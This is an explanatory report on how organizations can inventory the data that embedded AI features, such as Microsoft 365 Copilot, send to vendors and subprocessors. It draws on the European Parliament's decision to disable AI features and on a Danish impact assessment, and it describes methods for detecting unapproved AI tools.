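# Can organizations know which of their data reaches embedded AI services?

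## What embedded AI services are and what knowing their data flows would mean

An embedded AI service is an AI feature inside an operating system or application that an organization obtained for some other purpose, such as the "summarise" button in a mail program or the writing assistant in a word processor. These features often arrive in updates to software that staff have used for years, and many send the text they work on to a model in someone else's data centre. Each movement of particular data to a particular recipient is a data flow. To keep track of these flows, an organization draws up an inventory, a written list of its AI features and tools, the data each can receive, and the recipients. Embedded services are a separate problem from shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use at work without approval, because the organization approved the software but may never have considered the AI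 feature inside it.

On 16 February 2026, the European Parliament told its members by email that it had disabled the built-in AI features on their official devices. Politico saw the email, and most other coverage draws on its account. According to Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026), the measure covered writing assistants, summarising tools, webpage summarisers and enhanced virtual assistants, while email, calendars and documents kept working. The Parliament's IT staff had found that some features send data to cloud services for tasks that the device could handle itself. They could not establish how much data went to the service providers, and thought it safer to keep the features off until they could. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the measure as temporary, pending an assessment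 of what the features share and whether the devices could do all of the processing themselves.

The Parliament declined to name the features, operating systems or device makers, citing the "sensitive nature" of its security measures. The range of devices is also uncertain. Cyber Daily mentions tablets, The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) mentions tablets and smartphones, and Computing includes laptops. The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents other public bodies with the same equipment from reusing the finding. The email also advised members to check the AI settings on their private phones and tablets, which may well hold work email and whose settings the Parliament's technicians don't control.

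The European Parliament disabled AI functions on lawmakers' devices because it did not fully know which of its data reached the AI services. As far as anyone has reported, no leak prompted the decision. The OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns*, a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as a hazard because no harm had occurred.

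The Parliament's next public step was its own AI platform. By July 2026 about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of its staff, were using AI every day (Stanciuc, 2026, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*), and the Parliament was testing a service for them called EPGenAI Hub. TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (2026) lists its models as Llama, GPT-OSS, Mistral Small, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, and reports that the hub runs partly on the Parliament's infrastructure and partly on external hosting. In November the Parliament's secretary-general announced new guidelines, which will include a rule against putting sensitive files into public tools. The hub is for sensitive work, and commercial tools will remain available for the rest (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). Even with the hub, someone still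 has to know which models run on whose machines to tell where a given text goes.

### On the device and in the cloud

When a feature works on the device, the model is stored and runs on the tablet or laptop, so the email never leaves the machine. When the feature works in the cloud, the device sends the text to a data centre, where a model (usually a larger one) processes it and returns an answer. Encryption protects the text in transit. The receiving computer must still be able to read the text to process it, as TechRadar points out in an article on how Microsoft routes AI traffic. The organization then depends on the recipient's conduct and on the law of the recipient's country. According to Computing, European officials worry that providers in some jurisdictions may have to hand user data to the authorities, and that providers might use uploaded material to improve their models.

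Users usually cannot tell whether a feature processes data on the device or in the cloud, and its maker can move it from the device to the cloud in an update. Even when processing happens on the device, the software may still send its maker telemetry, which is technical data about use, such as which feature ran, when, and with what error.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a clerk in a public office opens an email thread about a supplier's late delivery and presses "summarise". This example uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office suite, because Microsoft documents it in some detail and the Parliament never named its own software.

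The click produces a prompt, a written instruction to a language model, together with the text of the thread. Before the prompt goes to the model, Copilot adds material from documents, mail or the web, a step called grounding. It finds this material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the organization's mail, chats and files. According to Microsoft's description of the architecture, Copilot reaches only what the signed-in user has permission to open. But in an office with old shared folders, a clerk may have permission to open thousands of files, and the prompt can include content that Copilot finds itself. The supplier's contract, or a colleague's note on the supplier's finances, could be sent with the thread even though the clerk opened neither.

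Other parts of the system can narrow or widen that selection. A sensitivity label is a mark on a document, such as "Confidential", that software is meant to respect. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive data and stop it from going to recipients who should not have it. A connector links the AI feature to another system, such as a database of case files, which gives grounding more data to draw from.

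Copilot then sends the grounded prompt to a model, and the clerk cannot see where that model runs. According to an older version of Microsoft's privacy documentation, calls go to the closest data centres in the region but can also go to other regions. More recently, Microsoft introduced "flex routing", which sends some European Copilot traffic to the United States, Canada or Australia when European data centres run short of capacity.

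The company that runs the model may also change. European data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to handle personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In this example the clerk's office is the controller and Microsoft is its processor. A company that the processor brings in is a subprocessor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became a subprocessor of Microsoft in January 2026, according to analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026). They report that when a Claude model answers, the data move from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States, whereas OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft therefore excludes Anthropic's models from its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe.

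If the organization allows web search and the prompt contains terms on which the web could help, Copilot then writes a query of a few words and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft states in its documentation on web search that the query never contains a whole email or document, and that it removes the identifiers of the user and the organization. However, the words of the query can come from a document that the user has open or refers to. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for a summary of an internal strategy paper on clean energy, and whether the fictional firm Fabrikam has announced something similar. Copilot sends Bing the query "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements". Removing the sender's identifiers does not remove names inside the query, and in another example the query contains a coworker's name and the product that the coworker was deciding about.

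Microsoft's legal role also changes at this step. It handles the prompt and the answer as a processor, under its data protection agreement with the customer, but it handles the search query as an independent controller, and neither that agreement nor the EU Data Boundary applies to the query. Microsoft separately promises, among other things, not to train foundation models on queries or share them with advertisers.

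By the time the summary appears on the clerk's screen, the request has left records in several places. Microsoft stores the prompt and the answer in the clerk's Copilot history, which the clerk can delete. Administrators can find the exact wording of any web query in the audit log, a record (usually held by the vendor) of who or what opened or changed which item and when. The clerk can see the queries for only 24 hours in Copilot's separate chat window, and not at all in the Copilot panes inside applications such as Word. The software also normally sends telemetry to its maker.

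A summary is about the simplest case. If the clerk had instead asked an AI agent to deal with the late delivery, a model would have chosen a series of actions and carried them out with tools. It might have read the contract, queried an order system and written to the supplier. The agent would have used delegated access, which is permission to act with the clerk's rights, usually through a stored token. Each action can create a new data flow, and the clerk may not have foreseen any of these flows.

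### Five questions for an inventory

The clerk's click may have sent data to several recipients under different terms. To describe this, an inventory has to include the answers to five questions.

| Question | Answer for the clerk's request |
|---|---|
| Which feature? | "Summarise" in the mail program, and web search, which has its own switch and its own terms |
| Which data? | The thread, any files that grounding added, and the words of the search query |
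| Which recipient? | Microsoft as processor, possibly Anthropic as subprocessor, and Bing, for which Microsoft is the controller |
| When? | The date and time of the click, because routing and settings can differ a day later |
| What does each recipient keep? | Copilot history, logged queries, telemetry, and anything the subprocessor retains |

An entry such as "Microsoft 365 Copilot; email and documents; Microsoft" describes the feature, the data and the recipient only loosely, though it would look complete to most readers. It doesn't show whether Microsoft acts as processor or controller, when the data is sent, or how long it is kept. European law requires organizations to keep records of how they handle personal data, but a record that lists only general categories can meet that requirement without describing any individual request.

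### Four grades of evidence

Two inventories can give the same answers on very different grounds, so a reader needs to know what stands behind each entry.

Most entries rest on a vendor's statement. Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), the risk analyses that European law requires before an organization handles personal data in ways likely to be high-risk, show how this happens. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template for public bodies that want to buy the product, with sample text in the customer's voice for the customer to adapt. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, drafted a DPIA for its own Copilot pilot of about 30 users. For an overview of the product and its handling of data, privacy and security, ICO (2024) referred readers to Microsoft's pages. Relying on Microsoft is reasonable because nobody outside the company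 knows the system better, but it means that agreement between the regulator's account of how Copilot works and Microsoft's documentation is not independent confirmation.

A setting is somewhat better evidence because it concerns the organization's own copy of the software, but it is easy to misread. Unless an administrator configures the policy for web search in Copilot, the search is generally available to users, except in Microsoft's cloud for US government customers, where it is off by default. An administrator can also block web search by disabling "optional connected experiences" in Office, but a user who turns off the similarly named privacy setting does not affect web search. Anthropic's models also have two settings, a general one for Anthropic as a subprocessor and a separate one for Copilot in the Office applications. Microsoft turns on the second by default for customers in the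 EU, the EFTA countries and the UK whose accounts date from after 25 March 2026. An administrator who checks only one of these settings learns little about the other. Any setting also records only what the software was instructed to do, not whether it followed the instruction.

The organization can test that by observing its own systems. A technician might put an unusual phrase into a test email, press "summarise", and watch which servers the device contacts and whether the phrase turns up in a search query. This produces evidence that the vendor did not write, but only about what happens on the organization's own equipment. Encryption hides the content from anyone who only watches the network, and whatever the vendor forwards to a subprocessor never crosses the organization's network. The test also covers only one version of the software on one day. The vendor's audit log is far more useful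 than general documentation because it describes particular events, but it is not independent observation, since the vendor wrote it and chose what to put in it.

Independent verification means that someone other than the vendor and the customer checks the vendor's claim against the vendor's own systems. An auditor with access to the servers could do this. Attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software a remote computer is running, could also do it for some claims. An analyst's article that relies on the vendor's documents does not qualify. Microsoft's assurance that it removes user and organization identifiers from search queries needs independent verification because the removal happens inside Microsoft's systems. A customer can read the words of a query but cannot see what was sent to Bing with them.

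### Possible flows and actual flows

CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns* reports that the Parliament's internal assessments found that some features "could send data to external cloud services". This is knowledge of possible flows, meaning those that the software and its settings permit. A record of actual flows would list what the features sent, from whose device and on which day. Organizations need both. A list of possible flows helps them decide whether to allow a feature, but they need a record of actual flows to tell a citizen whether her medical letter went to a language model.

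In Australia, a former contractor of the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, a state agency for disaster recovery, put part of a spreadsheet into ChatGPT without authorization. According to Cyber Daily, the government reported that the upload had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, and estimated from early forensic work that it affected up to 3,000 people. Investigators had a particular file to examine, but there is no such file for the clerk's summary, because the software selected the material and assembled the prompt. Reconstructing that prompt would require a record of what grounding fetched. Data lineage, a record of where data came from, what was done to it and where it went, is supposed to supply this history.

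Both kinds of record can mislead. A complete list of possible flows for Copilot would contain nearly everything that any user can open, so it would be of little help to an investigator. It would also go out of date whenever the vendor added a model or changed a default. A record of actual flows may be incomplete, so an empty entry can mean either that no data was sent or that nobody logged it.

Flex routing illustrates the difference between actual and possible data flows. An inventory might list "no processing outside Europe" for a European office that uses Copilot. That could be correct for actual flows so far, if European capacity has always sufficed, but it is wrong for possible flows unless an administrator has turned flex routing off. A colleague who relies on the inventory cannot tell from the entry which kind of flow its author meant.

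## Listing the AI features in approved software

Most organizations start with possible data flows, because their staff can already find much of the information in documents and settings. Someone goes through the software register, which lists the applications the organization has bought or approved, and enters each application's AI features in the inventory. Nearly every entry made this way is based on a vendor's statement or a setting.

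### From the register to the recipients

A register lists applications, but each application has to be split into its features because settings and data recipients differ between them. Microsoft 365 may take up a single line, for example, but Copilot's web search, Copilot in Excel and Copilot Studio (a tool for building AI agents) each have their own settings. Operating systems need a line too, although few people think of them as approved applications.

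The features appear in the admin console, the website where an organization's administrators configure a product for all its users. Microsoft's console has a page called "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors", where an administrator can allow or block Anthropic's models, and a separate entry for flex routing called "Flexible inferencing during peak load periods". For Copilot Studio and Microsoft's business applications, the flex routing switch is in a different console. Microsoft says this switch follows the main console's setting unless an administrator has made it stricter. The flex routing setting requires the AI Administrator role, while early in 2026 Microsoft let only global administrators change the Anthropic setting. A data protection officer who holds neither role has to view the settings with an administrator or ask for dated screenshots.

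A missing setting is hard to interpret. Microsoft does not offer the flex routing switch to customers with "multi-geo", an option for storing data in several regions. One such customer asked on a blog for administrators which default applied. The reply quoted Microsoft's sentence about the missing switch, but that sentence does not make clear whether the data can leave Europe.

Release notices fill some of these gaps. Microsoft announces changes in the Message Center, a feed inside the admin console, and numbers each post, so organizations can cite it in an inventory. But the posts can differ between customers. *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026), a blog article from Office 365 for IT Pros, reported that under notice MC1269223, flex routing would be on by default for European customers from 17 April 2026. A reader with a Dutch account then quoted notice MC1269219, under which it was off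 by default. Both notices may have been correct for the accounts that received them. Microsoft's public documentation gives a default only for accounts created after 25 March 2026, where flex routing is on, and refers older customers to the Message Center. Anyone who copies the default from a news article or another ministry's inventory may therefore record the wrong one.

The recipients are mostly named elsewhere. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a processor with general permission to use subprocessors must tell the controller before it adds or replaces one, so that the controller can object. Large vendors publish lists of subprocessors for this purpose, and Microsoft keeps its list on its Service Trust Portal. These lists show who may handle customers' data, but customers have to check the contract terms for the vendor's legal role for each feature,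 how long each recipient keeps the data, and whether anyone may train models on it.

Finally, each entry needs the feature's default setting, its current setting, the date someone checked it, and whether an administrator chose that setting or left it alone. This last detail will matter a great deal for European users of Copilot on 9 December 2026.

### Anthropic's changing place in Copilot

Before 2026, customers who wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's own commercial terms and data processing agreement. On 8 December 2025, Microsoft announced in notice MC1193290 that it would make Anthropic a subprocessor and turn on Anthropic's models by default for "many customers", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025). The change took effect on 7 January 2026 and brought Claude under Microsoft's data protection agreement.

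Microsoft turned the models on for most commercial customers and left them off in the EU, the UK and European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries. It did not offer them in its US government clouds because Anthropic's service there lacked FedRAMP certification, the federal security approval for cloud services. Microsoft introduced the change gradually until about the end of February, so in January, data from two customers with the same settings could have gone to different recipients.

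An American company that approved Copilot in 2025 approved a product in which OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's cloud. The following January, another company with different data centres could receive the same documents without the customer doing anything. Administrators could refuse, but Microsoft warned that some features would then become unavailable.

European customers had a safer default, though it did not hold everywhere for long. On 30 April, Microsoft's *MC1296489* (2026) announced that Claude would become an option for editing Word documents, off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. But the separate setting for Claude in the Office applications was to be on by default. Itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a repost of Microsoft's notice, gives a start date of 4 May, with processing outside the EU Data Boundary and Word to follow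 in the summer. As with flex routing, customers with older accounts had to find their default in their own notices. Anyone who assumed that the default in the Word notice also applied to Excel could have been wrong.

In November, Lamanna (2026), who runs Copilot at Microsoft, promised in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude would process the data of EU and EFTA customers inside the boundary by the end of the year. Lamanna added that the setting was disabled by default for these customers and that administrators could enable it. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that on 9 December Microsoft will enable Claude for every EU and EFTA customer that has not made a choice. The same date appears in erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026*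 (2026). Someone who read only Lamanna's post would have expected Claude to stay off until an administrator turned it on. Lamanna also did not address whether flex routing will apply to Claude once it runs inside the boundary, which determines whether an entry such as "Claude, EU only" would be accurate.

*Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report by The Register that Claude will be turned on by default for UK organizations that have not chosen a setting, while Anthropic processes the data in the United States rather than in Europe.

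Suppose two Danish agencies both have Claude switched off on 5 December, one because an administrator selected "disable" and the other because nobody ever opened the settings page. Both inventories can truthfully list Claude as off, but on 9 December Microsoft will leave it off at the first agency and enable it for all users at the second. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the inventory records whether an administrator chose the setting.

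For an EU or EFTA customer that never touched its settings, the entry for Claude would have needed four versions in about a year:

| From | Claude in Copilot | Terms and place of processing when used |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 January 2026 | Off | Anthropic's own terms |
| 7 January 2026 | Off | Microsoft's subprocessor, outside the EU Data Boundary |
| 4 May 2026 | On in Excel and PowerPoint for some customers | Microsoft's subprocessor, outside the EU Data Boundary |
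| 9 December 2026 | On for all users | Microsoft's subprocessor, with processing due to move inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year |

Even the last version doesn't show which terms cover the data Anthropic receives. Microsoft also offers more advanced Claude models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under a separate setting that is off by default. Anthropic stores the data these models receive, mostly for up to 30 days according to Constantin, and Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover the stored data. "Anthropic" in the recipient column can therefore mean either a subprocessor bound by Microsoft's terms or a company that holds the data under other terms. An organization that had limited Claude to the Office applications will also lose that option on 9 December and will have to choose between all users, no users, and named users or groups.

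Office 365 for IT Pros argues in its article on flex routing that, because of changes like these, European organizations can no longer assume Microsoft will make a feature opt-in if it affects where data goes. It says they now have to treat every Message Center post as a potential compliance problem. That is a lot of reading for a small public body, and it covers only one vendor. Microsoft does announce these changes, though, and administrators can reverse most of them in a minute. Microsoft also keeps a dated change log for its EU Data Boundary documentation, with a feed that alerts subscribers to updates. The log shows that information about Anthropic's models was added to the page on continuing data transfers on 7 January 2026, the day Anthropic became a subprocessor. It also shows that in April 2024 Microsoft removed an entry about data transfers by Forms because it had listed the transfer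 in error, so an inventory can be wrong even if it was copied faithfully from the documentation.

### The Danish state's assessment of Copilot

Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (version 2.0, 23 February 2026) may be the most thorough public attempt to use documents to describe Copilot's data flows. It is a 245-page data protection impact assessment. Økonomistyrelsen is the Danish state's agency for public finance and management, and Statens It runs IT for about 42,000 users in ministries, agencies and educational institutions. The assessment is a common basis that each authority has to supplement for its own work.

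Even the contracts are complicated. The authorities that Statens It serves sign a data processing agreement with Statens It, not with Microsoft. Statens It in turn has an agreement with Microsoft's Irish company. The authorities buy the licences through a reseller, Atea, which receives only aggregated data. For a ministry, Anthropic would be one more company down the chain.

The assessment covers three uses. In internal work, staff can have Copilot draft tender documents, summarise reports or prepare talking points. A support chat answers employees' questions on topics such as holiday rules and accounting. In casework, Copilot can draft letters and decisions to citizens, who do not use it themselves. The assessment does not cover automated decisions, profiling or chatbots for the public.

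Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It accept Microsoft's account that Copilot reaches only what the user may open. They say it chooses from that material using a semantic index, which represents pieces of text as lists of numbers and places texts with similar meanings close together. Copilot can therefore retrieve a document that shares no words with the request. This makes it hard for a clerk to predict from the wording of a request which files Copilot will send to the model with it.

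The Danish authorities also could not establish whether sensitivity labels, which can limit what Copilot reads, can limit it by task. Such a limit would keep text from a citizen's case out of a tender contract, even when the clerk drafting the contract is allowed to open the case. If labels cannot do this, only guidelines separate the three uses. Microsoft said at a workshop in November 2024 that Copilot could not take documents' metadata into account during grounding, so it was unclear how Copilot chooses between several versions of the same file. The authorities also could not establish whether the sources listed under an answer are all the sources Copilot used. An investigator who relied on that list to reconstruct a data flow might miss some documents.

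The widest gap concerned web search. According to the Danish assessment, a very short prompt may go to Bing unchanged. The assessment found no geographical limit on where Microsoft processes the queries, and Microsoft's official list of subprocessors named none for Bing. This may be because the list covers companies that handle data on the customer's behalf, whereas Microsoft handles Bing queries as a controller. The assessment therefore had to assume worldwide processing, potentially by all of Microsoft's subcontractors. Such an assumption is a sensible way to fill in a field when the vendor does not supply the answer.

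Another of their conclusions about web search, that the queries contain no personal data from case files, is weaker. It rests on an instruction to staff not to use the function for such data, and no technician has checked the queries themselves. The assessment does list the possibility that someone breaks the instruction as the last of its eleven risks.

#### Changed terms and functions

Risk 10 is that Microsoft changes its terms or functions in ways that disadvantage the people whose data the authorities hold. Microsoft's data protection agreement gives some protection. The terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription stay fixed for its duration, and a Danish enterprise agreement typically runs for three years. Microsoft may attach new terms to new features, but those terms do not apply to customers that don't use the features. If the new terms are materially worse, a customer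 can decline the feature without losing what it already has.

That clause helps a customer that notices the new feature. But if the feature is on by default, an employee can start using it before anyone responsible for the contract has read the terms.

Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It thought Microsoft was fairly unlikely to change its terms to people's detriment, citing its record of adding safeguards such as the EU Data Boundary. They thought it likely that Microsoft would add functions suited to new kinds of processing, and noted that terms and documentation had changed while they were writing. They rated the risk before any measures as medium for internal work and high for the support chat and casework. Their measures are a yearly plan for checking the contract and the product's functions, with a named party responsible, and the option of giving up Copilot, since the authorities can do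 their work without it. With these in place, they rated the risk low for internal work and medium for the other two uses.

New functions have appeared since February, as expected. Flex routing came in April, the separate Office setting in May, and the new default for Claude is due in December. Office 365 for IT Pros wrote about flex routing only ten days before it was due to take effect, so an annual review alone would have come too late. A yearly plan can include monthly checks, but the description of the measure sets no interval.

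#### Data sent through web search

Risk 11 is that staff unintentionally pass personal data to Microsoft, and to countries without adequate protection, through web search. The assessment rated this as fairly unlikely, even before measures to reduce it, on the grounds that Copilot sends short queries and never whole files, and that public employees know not to type personal data into a search engine. The second reason doesn't fit how the function works, because Copilot writes the query. An employee who would never type a citizen's name into Bing could still cause Copilot to send one from an open document.

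The initial risk rating was high for casework, where the consequences could be very serious, and medium for the other uses. The assessment lists five measures: guidelines, training, monitoring through audit logs and spot checks, regular evaluation, and a two-month pilot with selected staff. Logs and spot checks could reveal a name after Copilot had sent it, but none of the five would stop it from reaching Bing. An administrator can prevent that by turning off web search, but Copilot then loses access to current information from the web. The remaining risk was rated medium for internal work and casework, and low for the support chat. Internal work stayed at medium partly because staff might be less watchful there.

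#### The overall rating and its age

Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It rated the eleven risks together as low to medium once authorities carry out the measures. They concluded that authorities could lawfully use Copilot for the three purposes and did not have to consult the Danish data protection regulator first. The rating depends heavily on guidelines and training, so it doesn't apply to an authority that adopts the document without putting them in place. The passages on data access and web search rely on Microsoft's documentation and answers, whereas Dutch assessors of Copilot also measured its traffic.

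The Danish assessment's footnotes usually give the date on which someone last read each web page, so a reader can see how far the assessment has aged. An inventory should record these dates too. The assessment states that Microsoft's documentation lists no special transfers outside Europe for Copilot, and cites a page last read on 28 September 2025. That appears to be the page to which Microsoft added Anthropic's models on 7 January 2026, 47 days before the date of version 2.0. The first version, from 1 December 2025, predates the notice that announced the change.

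The conclusion may still have been right in February, but only because Claude was off by default in Denmark, which the passage does not mention. The passage on models describes them as coming from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. After 9 December that description will be incomplete, even if all the processing stays in Europe, unless Statens It, which manages the shared account, has blocked Claude.

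### A count from an invented register

A hypothetical municipality has 120 approved applications. Its staff check the consoles, notices and contracts and find AI features in 46 of the applications. For 11 of those 46, the vendor does not disclose where the processing takes place, so the staff cannot tell whose machines receive the data. If they count recipients as known only where the vendor discloses the location, they know the recipients for 35 of the 46 applications, or 76%.

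The percentage depends heavily on the choice of denominator. A summary for the municipality's management could equally state that 109 of the 120 applications (91%) raise no open question about processing location. That figure is correct, but no one found an AI feature in 74 of those 109. Both percentages also depend on the register and leave out every tool that staff use without approval.

Counting by application hides differences between features. Suppose Copilot is among the 35 because Microsoft states where its models run. If the municipality allows web search and follows the Danish reasoning about Bing, it does not know all of Copilot's recipients, and the count falls to 34 of 46, or 74%. Listing by feature would show the model and the search engine separately, marking one recipient as known and the other as unresolved.

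The figure also becomes outdated if nobody maintains the inventory. Suppose that over the next six months the vendors of 4 of the 35 applications add a new recipient, and 5 of the 74 applications without AI gain an AI feature whose recipients nobody has looked up. The staff then know the current recipients for 31 of 51 applications, or 61%, while the figure in the inventory is still 76%. To correct it, they can read the notices and subprocessor lists published since the date on each entry and open the consoles for the products that changed, without going through all 120 applications again. Contract renewals are a good time for a full review, because the vendor's current terms then replace the old ones.

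For the 11 undisclosed cases, the municipality can ask the vendor in writing and turn the feature off if it gets no usable answer. If it keeps the feature on, the entry should read "location unknown, assume worldwide", the same assumption made for Bing in the Danish paper, because a later reader could take a blank field to mean that the feature runs on the device.

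## Finding AI tools that nobody approved

The hypothetical municipality started from its software register, which leaves out tools that staff chose themselves. A planner may paste residents' objections into a free chatbot, and a developer may install a coding assistant. To add such tools to the inventory, the IT department has to ask staff or look for traces in records it keeps for other reasons.

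Unapproved AI tools are a form of shadow IT, the hardware, software and services that employees use without the IT department's approval. Researchers have studied shadow IT for more than a decade. According to the summary of this research in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), departments often need a tool sooner than the central IT office can supply it, cloud services make it easy to get one, and the people who get one this way are rarely malicious.

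They cite a 2019 review by Klotz and colleagues of 107 studies, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. A chief information officer's own estimate is therefore a poor basis for an inventory, though the review does not show how many tools any particular organization has missed. Another study followed 27 shadow systems after organizations had discovered them. Some organizations phased the systems out or replaced them, while others kept them under the management of either the IT department or the staff who used them.

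### Records that contain traces

Many organizations route web traffic through a proxy, a server that logs which sites each computer contacts. Discovery software compares the log with a catalog of known services. Microsoft's catalog lists more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, and its software cannot discover an application that is missing from the list. Records of domain lookups, which turn a site's name into a network address, allow a similar comparison with less detail. Both methods work well when an employee opens ChatGPT in a browser at the office, but they miss laptops that connect from home without the proxy and models that run on the device. They also cannot show which program opened a connection, so an approved application and a home-made script that call the same provider look alike. Decrypting the traffic or analysing its pattern can reveal more, but takes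 much more work.

Sign-in records are better at showing what a tool can reach. When an employee connects an AI meeting assistant to a work calendar, a consent screen lists the permissions it requests, and clicking "Allow" gives it delegated access. Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, points out that this can happen without any procurement meeting or security review. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands and manages files, can reach a company's chat, calendars and drives through the same kind of consent, according to Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap*. The identity system normally lists each grant with its user and permissions, and an administrator can copy these into the inventory as possible data flows. But the list omits chatbots that employees paste text into and tools they open with private accounts, because neither needs a grant.

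Expense claims and company card statements can reveal a subscription, who paid for it and since when, but they don't reveal free tools, which are the larger problem. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that most employees who use AI at work use free, public tools. Canale and Soulis report that survey's figures as 70% for free public tools and 42% for employers' tools, so some people use both.

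An administrator can also list the extensions in the browsers that the organization manages. Some extensions are AI tools themselves and may have permission to read every page the employee opens. The organization can also install a monitoring extension. Obsidian Security, which sells one, recorded 69,749 interactions in 30 days between users and AI features inside approved web applications (*Shadow AI isn't just new tools*, 2026). The company points out that permission scans, configuration reviews and network alerts can identify an AI tool but cannot show when somebody uses an AI feature inside an approved application. This makes browser monitoring one of the few methods that also covers embedded services. Obsidian does not state how many customers or employees produced the interactions, so readers cannot calculate a rate. Its claim that the browser is the only place to observe such use is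 too strong, because people also use AI features in desktop and phone applications.

Laptop scans, usually run by security software already on the machine, list the installed programs. They miss scripts that need no installation, and they do not show whether anyone uses an installed program. Microsoft's security software now also looks for AI agents running on a laptop, but Canale and Soulis note that it works from a list of named products. None of these scans covers employees' own phones, so the organization has to ask employees which AI tools they use there.

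### Surveys of employees

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, of whom 32,352 were employees. KPMG funded the work, and University of Melbourne researchers carried it out independently. Among employees, 58% said they intentionally used AI at work regularly, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% said they had avoided revealing that they used it. In addition, 48% said they had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public AI tool.

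These figures rest on broad wording. "Regular" use includes use every few months, and only about a third of employees used AI weekly or more. The 44% includes people who broke policy "rarely"; 31% did so at least sometimes. Excluding "rarely" also lowers the share for concealment, from 61% to 42%.

The 44% also does not measure the use of unapproved tools. Employees can break policy by giving an approved tool the wrong data, and if their employer has no policy, they can use any tool without breaking one. Only two in five said their employer had a policy on generative AI, and 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

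Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may have under-reported behaviour that reflects badly on them, even in an anonymous survey. Using online panels may instead have raised the reported rates, because people who answer surveys online are probably more comfortable with new software than those who don't, even though the samples closely matched each country's population on age, gender and region. The survey also excluded passive use, such as AI in email filters and search engines, so it provides little evidence about embedded AI that works in the background.

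More recent surveys give higher figures, but they are hard to compare. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. In June, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. Banned tools are also unapproved, so the second figure should not be higher if similar people had answered similar questions in both surveys. Neither figure can be compared with the 44% to show a trend.

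An anonymous survey of its own staff would be more useful to the municipality than any of these percentages. The municipality could ask staff which tools they use and for which tasks, and the IT department could then search the proxy log for any tools it had not thought to look for.

### Surveys of managers and breach studies

Surveys of managers measure what managers believe. AvePoint, a data management company, and Osterman Research asked 750 leaders responsible for information, data security or AI whether staff used unsanctioned AI tools. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that the share who could not tell rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. For AI agents, the share was 21.1%. Organizations may have lost track of more tools, or more leaders may have realised how little they knew. If IT chiefs underestimate shadow AI as they have underestimated shadow IT, many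 of the 82.4% who gave an answer are wrong.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition of this yearly study to cover shadow AI. The Ponemon Institute conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 breached organizations (VentureBeat, 2025), and one in five of the organizations reported a breach involving shadow AI. The next edition covered 602 organizations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). It found that shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous share (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). More than two-thirds of the organizations had no governance processes to limit it.

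Every organization in the sample had suffered a breach, so the 43% figure does not apply to organizations in general. Showing that shadow AI makes a breach more likely would require a comparison group without breaches. Part of the increase may come from investigators having learned to look for AI tools.

In the 2025 study, organizations with high levels of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. Adebayo writes that shadow AI "added" that amount, but these organizations may also have weaker security in general, which would raise their costs anyway. VentureBeat reports an average cost of $4.63 million for breaches involving shadow AI and $4.44 million for all breaches. The difference is $190,000, or about 4%, although VentureBeat calls it nearly 16%.

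### Measured activity and vendors' customers

Logs record what computers did, so they don't depend on employees remembering or admitting which tools they used. But a count of visits to a chatbot's website doesn't measure how much company data was sent, because one visit may be an employee looking up a recipe and another can carry an entire case file. Many published measurements also come from security companies' own customers, who bought a discovery product and may differ from other organizations.

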